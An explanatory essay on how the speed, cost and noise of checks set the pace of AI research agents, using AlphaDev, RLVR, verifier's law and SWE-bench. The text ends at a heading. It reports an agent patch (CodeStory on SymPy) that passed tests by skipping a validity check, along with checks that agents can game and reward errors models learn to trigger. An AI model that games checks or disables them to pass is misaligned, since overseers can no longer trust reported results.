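# Why AI agents close the research loop faster in code, mathematics and simulation than in empirical science

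## The research loop and the kinds of check that can close it

An AI research agent is a software system that carries out part of a scientific project and chooses its own next action. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools for searching the literature and for writing and running code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, excludes any in which a person directs every step.

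*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that covers a whole research project. Within a chosen area of machine learning, it proposes ideas, drops those too similar to published work, writes and runs the experiments, drafts a paper and reviews it. The team picked three of its papers and submitted them to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold. The team chose machine learning because every experiment could run on a computer. They suggest that the approach could work in other sciences wherever someone can run the experiments and collect the data.

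Research in any field follows a cycle, the research loop: propose an idea, test it, check the result and choose the next step. A check, or verifier, is any procedure that determines whether, or how well, a proposed result succeeds. An agent closes the loop when it can repeat the cycle without a person supplying the check. A computer can test a small program in a fraction of a second, while a trial of a new drug takes years, so the same agent may complete thousands of cycles in one field and a handful in another.

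### One turn of the loop

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that writes programs for sorting short lists of numbers as a one-player game. AlphaDev learns by trial and error rather than from text, but its loop has the same four steps. It proposes a processor instruction to add to the program. The computer runs the program on test lists. The check compares each output with the correctly sorted list and turns the result, together with the program's length or running time, into a reward. A neural network trained on earlier games then guides the choice of the next instruction. For lists of three numbers, the best human program had 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17.

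That reward combines two quite different checks. One is correctness, which a tester can settle conclusively in this case. If a program only compares and moves three numbers, its behavior depends only on their order, and three numbers have just 13 possible orders, counting ties, so the tester can try them all.

A program's speed has to be measured. Mankowitz and colleagues, who developed AlphaDev, first used program length as a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure when the one they care about is too slow or costly to measure. Shorter programs ran faster as long as they contained no branches. For programs with branches, length was no longer a reliable guide to speed, so the team had to time them on real machines. They took 1,000 measurements, each over 10,000 random inputs, and used the fifth percentile because they assumed that most disturbances can only slow a program down. They timed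 fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs AlphaDev generated and relied on the network's own predictions for the rest.

Outsiders could dispute the speed of AlphaDev's sorting program. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) reports a benchmark that a plain C++ routine finished in 260,922 nanoseconds and AlphaDev's program in 272,347. The gap is about 6 percent after subtracting the overhead common to both. This was one run with one compiler, so it is weak evidence about speed in general. Timings like these could not cast doubt on whether AlphaDev's program sorts correctly.

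### Three properties of a test

The sorting example combines three properties that people often confuse. Research is *executable* if its test is a program that a computer can run. It is *replayable* if someone can restore the starting state and run the steps again with the same or a controlled outcome. A claim is *formally checkable* if it is written in a logical language in which a program can check every step of its proof. Proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical proofs this way.

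A formally checkable claim is also executable and replayable, because the checker is a program that returns the same result every time. An executable check may not be replayable, however. For example, anyone can time a program on a shared machine, but nobody can restore the exact load on that machine a second later. A replayable result also may not be formally checkable. Fixing a game-playing program's random choices makes its games exactly replayable, but doesn't prove how well it plays against unfamiliar opponents.

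| Research | Executable | Replayable | Formally checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bug fix | Yes, through tests | Mostly; timing and outside services vary | Only against a formal specification, which few programs have |
| Machine learning training run | Yes | Largely; bit for bit only with special arithmetic | No, if the claim is that one recipe beats another |
| Fluid simulation | Yes | Largely, with the same limits | Parts of the mathematics; not the match to a real flow |
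| Enzyme assay | No | No; a new sample repeats the protocol, not the event | No |
| Drug trial | No | No; patients cannot return to their earlier state | No |

### The training run, an experiment inside a computer

The third row needs more explanation because so much agent research consists of training runs. In a training run, a program adjusts a model's parameters, which may number in the billions, until the model predicts its data well. The run is executable, but whether it is replayable depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ in its last digits from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and another model of chip splits it differently. Most training software can repeat a run on the same machine but not on a different one.

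In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences by fixing the order of every operation. They released a language model of 1.6 billion parameters, along with software that lets an outsider replay any step of its training, bit for bit, on ordinary hardware. Training was about five times slower than with optimized standard software. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, also has a training system that is deterministic from end to end.

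They show only whether a particular program, run on particular data, produced a particular model. Researchers usually want to know whether one training recipe is better than another, and a perfect replay doesn't help with that because it also reproduces the effects of luck. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. Tiny differences grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial parameters led to a vastly different final model.

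Several groups have measured how much chance affects training results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five models with 300 million parameters and found a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the final loss, a measure of prediction error, when both the initial parameters and the data order varied. Varying either one alone produced nearly the same spread. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated a comparison with three random seeds. The average score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either harm or benefit. The study's main results still come from single runs, because more would have required too much computing.

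The error bars that papers normally print reflect which questions happened to be in the test, but not how much the score changes when a model is retrained with a different random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) put the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 percentage points for a test of 1,000 questions, and found that retraining the same recipe with other seeds moved the score about twice as much.

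An agent that keeps every change that improves its score will also keep some that scored well by chance. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a widely copied minimal agent, edits a training program, trains for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the score improved. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, according to *karpathy/autoresearch*. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) adds a check for chance improvements to this kind of loop. Its system estimates σ, the standard deviation of the score when the same code runs on different seeds, and immediately accepts any improvement larger than 2σ. For a smaller improvement, it runs the code again on a new seed and accepts the change only if both runs beat the current best.

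The guard would still let through at least a third of useless changes, compared with half under the naive rule, until a lucky score becomes the current best and is harder to beat. If a change has no effect, its two scores and the recorded score of the current best are three draws from the same distribution, and the current best is the lowest of the three one time in three.

Chance enters through the way an idea is coded as well as through seeds. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write several independent programs for the same written idea and scored them on how well they sorted table rows into classes. In two versions of the experiment, the program that had won the selection beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points on fresh data, while new programs written for the winning ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the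 difference, and on the median task it was about 0.03 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Whatever the size of the effect, a score is evidence about a program and only indirectly about the idea it implements.

Machine learning is therefore an empirical science whose experiments run on computers. *Position* (2024), a paper on the field's research methods, concludes that no single empirical study in machine learning can prove anything with absolute certainty, which is also true in biology. Machine learning experiments are easier to repeat than biological ones, but this advantage disappears as models grow. *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers retraining large language models to measure seed noise too expensive and proposes a substitute measured over the last part of a single training run.

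### A ladder of checks

Checks also differ in how easily a false claim can pass them. Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers by their soundness (whether passing implies that the claim is true) and their resistance to gaming (how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right).

| Tier | What supplies the check | Where it is typical |
|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving |
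| II | Running the result against tests | Coding agents |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Automated laboratories, physics |
| IV | Tracing claims to cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Learned or stand-in scores | Agents that optimize an internal metric |
| VI | Expert opinion | Work shared between people and AI |
| VII | Agreement among agents, activity logs | Multi-agent systems |
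| VIII | A model's own judgment | Language models as reviewers |

A software test ranks above a physical measurement only because a passed test proves that the program behaved as required on that input, whereas a correct measurement can arise from the wrong mechanism. The ranking does not imply that software tests reveal more about nature. Tier III also includes both simulators and instruments, although a simulator can only return consequences of the equations someone gave it.

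The tiers classify checks rather than systems, and one project can use several. A proof that a proof assistant accepts has passed a tier I check, but Ding and colleagues see only a tier V or tier VIII check on whether the formal statement captures the question a mathematician had in mind. An agent that schedules telescopes learns from the observations whether its choice of target was good, but nothing in its loop tests its interpretation of the spectrum.

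A high tier does not protect against a badly built check either. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that set out to improve published tables of sorting networks, the fixed comparison patterns behind many short sorting programs. The agent wrote its own executable check. In one run the score's direction was reversed, and no safeguard caught the error because the validation step checked the score's values but not its direction.

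A check's speed is independent of its place on the ladder. Proof assistants are usually both quick and hard to fool. Mankowitz and colleagues proved, by checking every possibility, that no program built from AlphaDev's instructions sorts three numbers in fewer than 17 steps. That check was as trustworthy as any and ran entirely on computers, but it took more than three days, and doing the same for four numbers was infeasible. A well-run enzyme assay is also trustworthy but slow.

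A model's opinion is a fast but weak check. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as well overall as human reviewers agreed with one another, but it erred towards acceptance. Lu and colleagues report that it accepted 45 percent of rejected papers from before 2025 and 52 percent of those from 2025. The figure for human reviewers, from an experiment at another conference, was 17 percent, though they wrongly rejected far more good papers. If we treat the conference's decisions as correct, the automated reviewer's acceptances of rejected papers are false passes, meaning wrong results that the check accepts. Inside a loop, false passes do more damage than wrongful rejections because the agent builds on them.

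One option is to use the two kinds of check for different jobs. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes that an easily obtained signal should guide the agent's search, while a separate check that the agent cannot optimize against determines what counts as a discovery. The paper leaves to future work the controlled comparisons that would support this. In AlphaDev, a modest precedent, predicted speed guided the search and measured speed determined the outcome.

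Few agents have a strong outside check within the loop. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that feed results back into the next step. Only one, a materials-science platform from 2020 called CAMEO, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment. Seven relied on internal metrics, benchmark scores or automated reviews, and the ninth showed no evidence of a working feedback mechanism. These numbers are rough because the survey concentrates on computational research, and a second coder, working from abstracts alone, agreed on the level of autonomy for only five of ten systems.

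### Where the advantage should end

The research loop is the same in a laboratory as on a computer. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) compares its own agents, which speed up scientific software under automatic correctness tests, with SynAgent, which synthesizes materials in a physical laboratory. Both form hypotheses, test them and revise, but SynAgent gets its results from physical experiments rather than from running software.

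Computational checks shorten the loop because they return results sooner, cost less to repeat and run without a person present, so an agent gets more attempts and learns more from each. This fits what AI researchers call verifier's law, the rule of thumb that AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. If agents made as much progress with slow, noisy checks, this part of the thesis would be wrong.

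The advantage ends when a claim is about something outside the computer. A Lean proof can be checked entirely inside it. A training run also happens there, but it doesn't include the larger model to which a developer hopes to apply the result. A fluid simulation solves equations that describe the fluid, so it can't by itself confirm how the real fluid behaves. Before a drug trial, nothing in the computer can establish the outcome, which, as Ding and colleagues put it, "cannot be computed". A simulator accurate enough to replace the experiment would extend the advantage to more claims, but how often that happens has to be established from evidence in each field.

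## How the speed, cost and noise of a check set the pace of research

Cycle time is the time from one proposal to the next proposal that can use its result. It has four parts: proposing the idea, running the test, checking the result and waiting. Waiting covers delays that add no information, such as a queue for a machine, a shipment of reagents or an ethics committee's decision. Language models have made proposing much faster, but how much this speeds up research depends on how long the other three parts take.

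### The limit on faster thinking

Suppose a programmer needs four hours to think of a change and write it, and the test takes five minutes. One cycle takes 245 minutes. An agent that does that work in two minutes cuts the cycle to 7 minutes, so the loop runs 35 times faster. If the test is instead a laboratory assay that takes five days, the agent cuts the cycle from 7,440 minutes to 7,202, and the loop runs about 3 percent faster.

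To generalize, write *P*, *E*, *C* and *W* for the four parts and *T* for their sum. If proposing becomes *s* times faster, the loop speeds up by a factor of *T* / (*P*/*s* + *E* + *C* + *W*). With τ for the share of the cycle that proposing used to take, *P*/*T*, this becomes

speedup = 1 / (1 − τ + τ/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) uses it to show how much a program gains from extra processors when only part of the program can use them. As *s* grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − τ). Even instant thinking could therefore speed up the programmer's loop by a factor of at most 49. The limit for the biologist's loop is 1.03, and an agent that thinks in two minutes has already nearly reached it.

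Faster thinking also widens the gap between fields. The programmer completes about 30 cycles for each of the biologist's at human speed, and about 1,000 with the agent.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided biomedical research into nine tasks, of which only carrying out the experiment is physical. They estimated from published reports that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast, and that future systems could speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical ones by up to 25 times. The overall gain depends heavily on the physical tasks. If experiments take half of a project's time and don't get faster, a 100-fold gain everywhere else makes the project just under twice as fast. If experiments also became 25 times faster, the project would be 40 times as fast.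 The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments.

Some of the time spent on experiments is waiting. One protein engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed took six months, including shipping delays. Its developers thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. Other delays are institutional. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points to data-access approvals, legal agreements between universities, hiring and peer review, and finds that AI improves almost none of them.

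Thinking can also limit the pace of research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supposes that 90 percent of scientific labor is routine work that agents speed up, and that the other 10 percent is insights that have to come one after another, which limits the overall speedup to 10-fold. The paper considers this consistent with the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. The fit is loose, because a 10-fold limit means 10 years at best, and the 10-fold speedup of routine work that the paper calls plausible yields only a 5.3-fold speedup overall, or about 19 years.

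All these calculations assume that the number of cycles stays the same, but faster thinking may reduce it by allowing better planning. A contributor to *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online debate about AI research, grants that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for running them slowly. If better planning let the biologist reach an answer in five assays instead of ten, the work would go twice as fast, while shorter thinking time alone gains only 3 percent.

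There is reason to doubt that planning can replace most experiments, even in machine learning. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each employee. Forethought's main conclusion was that the computing power available for experiments would probably still limit progress. Five interviews about an imagined company are weak evidence, but the interviewees run such experiments for a living.

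### The price of noise

If a test is noisy, an agent has to repeat it before choosing the next step. Suppose the agent compares two treatments, or two training recipes, by measuring each one *n* times. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

To detect δ reliably, the agent needs it to be *z*₁ + *z*₂ standard errors wide. The first term limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, and the second limits the risk of missing a real one. Solving for *n* gives the number of measurements in each group, or arm:

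*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²(σ/δ)²

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, which makes *z*₁ 1.96, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which makes *z*₂ 0.84. For an effect of half a standard deviation, σ/δ is 2 and *n* is about 63 per arm, or 126 measurements in all. An effect half that size needs four times as many. If the result is the same every time, as with a proof checker, one measurement per arm is enough.

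Noise also lengthens loops on computers. The 300-million-parameter models in the previous section had a standard deviation of 0.0082 in their final loss, so detecting an improvement of 0.0041 would require 63 training runs of each recipe. An agent with five-minute runs, like Karpathy's autoresearch, would need ten and a half hours to complete 126 of them. The same number of five-day assays, run one after another, would take 630 days. Pairing trials that share starting conditions can reduce the number needed in both settings.

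### What parallel experiments can shorten

Few laboratories would run those assays one after another. If a laboratory has room for *m* assays at once, the comparison takes 2*n*/*m* rounds, rounded up, and the cycle time becomes

*T* = *P* + (number of rounds) × *E* + *C* + *W*

A laboratory that can run 20 assays at a time needs seven five-day rounds, or 35 days, to complete 126. If it can run all 126 at once, it needs five days. It still pays for 126 assays, so running them in parallel saves time but leaves most of the cost.

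An automated chemistry workflow described in the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. This was about 40 times as fast as doing them by hand, at an estimated half a day per experiment. If all 16 places were always full, parallel handling accounts for a factor of 16, and quicker, round-the-clock work accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.7.

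Running experiments in parallel doesn't save time when each one depends on the result of the one before. A chemist with a list of 100 reaction conditions can try them all in one five-day round, given enough equipment. But if the chemist needs the results of each round to choose the next, ten rounds take 50 days no matter how much equipment there is. Extra equipment also can't shorten a single experiment, such as growing cells for five days.

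A round of parallel attempts also lasts as long as its slowest attempt, even on a computer. *Libra* (2026) found that, while training a model on programming tasks, the longest 10 percent of attempts accounted for more than half of the time spent producing attempts, and machines that had finished early sat idle.

### Searching with a check

Agents can use a check to search for a solution to a particular problem. The simplest method is to make many attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

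1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, 300 attempts will include at least one right answer about 95 percent of the time. If the attempts run one after another, 300 five-minute tests take 25 hours and 300 five-day assays take just over four years.

Progress across a set of problems is slower than the formula suggests for any one of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues traced this to a small group of problems on which *p* is tiny (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025). If *p* is 1 in 100,000, then 300 attempts bring the chance of success to only 0.3 percent. Each problem's failure rate still falls exponentially with *k*, but if enough problems are very hard, the set's shortfall from full success shrinks only as a power of *k*.

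A right answer among many attempts is useful only if the agent can identify it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both how often repeated attempts produce a right answer and how well that answer can be identified. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of bug reports from real software projects, a model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time, which made one attempt per bug, fixed 43 percent. The projects' own tests identified the successful fixes.

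The results were different on mathematics word problems, where the model had no automatic check. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when the team picked an answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Nearly every problem had a right answer among the attempts, and the selection methods missed more than half of them. Today's models are far stronger, but choosing the right answer without a check is still a research problem. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) proposes a selection signal that needs no checker and reports that it rivals voting.

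An imperfect check also limits how reliable the accepted answers can be, however many attempts the agent makes. If 1 percent of attempts are right, and the check accepts all of those and 1 percent of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they counted the harm done by accepting wrong answers.

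### Training with a check

An agent can search for an unknown answer only if it can check that answer directly. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own test, such as coding tasks with test cases, from problems like those in mathematics competitions, whose solutions a program can check only against an answer key. An open research question has no answer key, but old problems with known answers can still help train the model that will work on it.

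Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding outputs that an automatic check accepts. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularized the method and describes each step in detail.

One step uses 32 questions. The model writes 16 answers to each, 512 in total. For a mathematics question, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming question, it runs the code on test cases. A right answer earns a reward, and there is a separate reward for following the required format. The training software then compares each reward *r* with the others in its group of 16:

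advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Without the format reward, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and limits how much a single step can change the model.

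If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When each answer has a 1 percent chance of being right, a group of 16 contains at least one right answer only about 15 percent of the time. Pass-or-fail training therefore works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally.

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, which required about 5.3 million checked answers. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The company generated answers in batches of 8,192, each enough for 16 steps, so the training took about 650 batches. If each check were a five-day assay, those batches would take almost nine years, even if all 8,192 assays in a batch ran at once.

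Checks take longer when the model has to work inside a software project than when it only has to write down an answer. In an experiment on SWE-bench tasks, *PEARL* (2026) found that producing and running the attempts took 81.8 percent of the total time, even though this stage had four times as many GPUs as the stage that updated the model.

Part of that time goes to setting up and running the software environment. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured it separately from the model's computation. An attempt with 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest kind of environment and 42.5 on the slowest. A million attempts would take 6,495 hours of machine time on the fastest and 11,811 on the slowest. The team works for a company that sells such environments, so its comparison of products should be read with some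 caution, but even 42.5 seconds is far less time than an assay takes.

Cheap checks also make noise easier to tolerate, because training averages over so many of them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in these rewards. When errors are random, they shrink the average learning signal by a factor of

*J* = 1 − (rate of accepting wrong answers) − (rate of rejecting right ones)

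If 40 percent of verdicts of each kind are wrong, *J* is 0.2. In one study in the review, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without the errors. But another model collapsed at an error rate of 30 percent. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, even if they are rare at first.

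### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalized these observations in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His verifier's law states that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for verifiability, each affecting a different part of the research loop.

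| Condition | What it requires | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Makes an automatic check possible |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | Shortens executing and checking |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Allows more attempts per round |
| Low noise | The result closely tracks quality | Reduces the number of repeats |
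| Continuous reward | Solutions can be ranked, beyond pass or fail | Gives a signal even when every attempt falls short |

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and scoring them, has worked on it. Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years. A new diet is at the other extreme, because anyone can propose one in a sentence but testing it would take years.

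Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. He also observes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without the first four conditions, which weakens the evidence because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The word "proportional" is also imprecise, since Wei offers no scale for measuring verifiability. In addition, anyone can explain away an unsolved task by calling it unsolvable.

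A solution that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. A fast check lets an agent make more attempts (*k* in the search formula) but does not change the chance that each one succeeds (*p*). Training can raise *p*, but usually only if some attempts already succeed or a graded score shows which failures came closest.

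The record of discoveries in 2026 supports the law only in part. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an analysis from August of that year, looked for changes in the rate of progress in three areas:

- Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found.
- Mathematics sped up somewhat, with AI helping to solve three problems from well-known lists.
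- Seven series of optimization records showed no clear change, although a computer can score them. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at about its usual rate.

AI agents collected the data, and the people who audited it warn that mistakes probably remain. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical fields may speed up first because automatic verification has removed a bottleneck there, and the progress in mathematics fits that suggestion.

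The optimization records are a difficult case for Wei's claim. Companies may be keeping their best results secret, or spending more on finding vulnerabilities than on breaking records, and either explanation would be consistent with what he says about training. Still, verifiability alone did not predict which field would speed up. Wei's claim is better read as a tendency than a law, and he calls it "verifier's rule" in another version, *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. Good checks make large-scale training and search possible, but the difficulty of the problem and the money spent on it also matter.

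### Is checking easier than finding?

Verifier's law draws on the common experience that an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. Computer scientists make this idea precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A program can quickly solve any problem in P, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For any problem in NP, a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Most experts believe that the two classes are different, which would mean that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show a related result for software in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, proving that finding true statements about a program's behavior is, in a precise sense, harder than checking them.

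*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an online essay, objects that NP is a biased sample of problems because it contains only those whose answers are easy to check. Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

Readers of the essay replied that this compares writing one convenient program with judging every possible program. If the question is the same for both sides and any valid kind of proof is allowed, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker could ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. Others pointed out that verifying an answer normally means checking the evidence supplied with it. A customer who wants a program that halts can demand a proof that it does and reject any program without one. Similarly,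 it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard for a stranger to recognize the result as such a product, unless the person who multiplied them reveals the primes.

These replies are convincing where an agent can attach a proof or a working demonstration to its answer, but weaker when the claim is that something never happens. An agent can prove that software has a vulnerability by exploiting it, which may be one reason the discovery of vulnerabilities sped up so much. To show that the software has none, it would have to rule out every possible attack. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a much wider disagreement to how easy it is to verify solutions. It says that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, regards this as generally easy, and that anyone who agrees has reason to believe that people can safely delegate work.

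For empirical research, P versus NP is only a loose analogy. It concerns how the number of computing steps grows with the size of a problem, and it assumes that someone can write down a proof for a program to check. No document can prove that an untested drug works, because the evidence doesn't exist until patients have taken it. Wei makes no claim about how long AI will need to solve a problem. He extends his rule to physical tasks, such as finding the best catalyst for a reaction, provided that people can measure the results quickly and at scale. Laboratories may be able to do this for catalysts, but not for a diet whose benefits take years to appear, because the study has to last that long.

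## Running code and unit tests

Software developers already had many fast, repeatable checks before AI agents arrived. A unit test is a short program that calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Programmers have long written such tests to make sure new features don't break old ones, and AI developers could use them as ready-made checks.

### One bug, from report to fix

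SymPy is an open-source Python library for algebra. A user reported that it crashed when creating a point with coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic simplification was off. The error was "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. The report became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from the larger SWE-bench. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes how an agent called CodeStory handled it.

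An agent starts with the bug report and a snapshot of the project from just before a human fixed the bug. It works in an isolated environment, usually a container, with the right versions of Python and the project's libraries. The report includes three lines of code, and running them reproduces the crash. Python then prints the chain of function calls that led to the error, down to the line that raised it.

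That line computes the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises an error unless the result is zero. With simplification off, SymPy leaves the imaginary part as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true. CodeStory's edit skipped the whole check whenever simplification was off, and the tests passed.

Each stage of such a task gives the agent different information. The times below are rough and depend on the project.

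| Stage | What the agent learns | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the environment | Whether the project runs at all | Seconds from a prepared image, minutes or more from scratch |
| Running the reported example | Whether the bug appears, and on which line | Seconds |
| Compiler or type checker | Whether the parts of the code fit together, with the location of any mismatch | Seconds to minutes |
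| Tests that must change from fail to pass | Whether the reported behavior has changed | Seconds |
| Tests that must keep passing | Whether the edit broke something else | Seconds for one file, up to hours for a large suite |

Python runs without a separate compiler or type checker, so many mistakes appear only when the faulty line runs. A compiler for a language such as Rust rejects many of them before the program runs.

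Most actions took less than 0.3 seconds in the environments that Graviet and colleagues timed, not counting the model's own computation. On a recent set of harder tasks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) found that agents took a median of 33 to 166 steps per attempt, depending on the model.

SWE-bench hides the tests that decide the final grade, so an agent has only the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. A working solution that uses another name fails with the message "cannot import name 'get_annotation'". An agent that saw this message could fix the problem with one more edit, but the benchmark doesn't show it.

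### Where the tests come from

SWE-bench takes its tests from past code changes. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python projects, and each pairs a bug report or feature request with the code change that resolved it. Developers who fix a bug usually add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The benchmark can reuse that test with little extra work, but the developer wrote it to confirm one particular fix, not to judge every other fix someone might propose.

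When a project has no suitable test, a model can write one from the bug report. If an older program already does the job, its outputs can serve as the expected results. Jain's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (2026), studies both approaches. Jain defines an executable specification as anything runnable that exposes a program's behavior to an automated system. Examples include tests, programs that generate test inputs, and timed workloads.

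In one of Jain's experiments, verifiers chose among 26 candidate patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. A verifier that ran model-written tests scored 43.7 percent, and one that rated the record of the agent's work without running any code scored 42.8 percent. Together they scored 51.0 percent, or about 36 more of the 500 problems than the better verifier alone. This gain suggests that the two make different mistakes. The small gap between their separate scores also suggests that running tests gives little advantage when the tests are a model's guesses.

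A reference program removes most of the guesswork from testing. Jain's Syzygy system translated Zopfli, a 3,000-line Google compression library, from C to Rust. It ran the C program, recorded how each function behaved, and turned the recordings into tests for the translated functions. Jain then checked the finished translation against the original on 1,000,000 inputs.

If the translation were wrong on more than about 3 inputs in a million, the chance that a million random inputs all match would be below 5 percent. A clean run is therefore strong evidence that the translation matches the C program on inputs like those tested. It gives much less assurance about unusual files that the input generator rarely produces, and it can't detect bugs copied from the C program, since both versions would produce the same wrong output.

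Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026. Each task gives an agent a compiled reference program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and six hours to write a replacement. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database SQLite. Another agent wrote the grading tests by probing the original program, and each test had to pass on the original and fail on a dummy.

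The four leading agents in Meta's study spent 23 to 34 percent of their actions running the original program to see what it did. Much of this work resembles experimental science, since the agent forms a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism, tries an input and revises the hypothesis. But the agent can repeat an experiment immediately and as often as needed, which a biologist can't do with a cell.

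### What a passing suite leaves open

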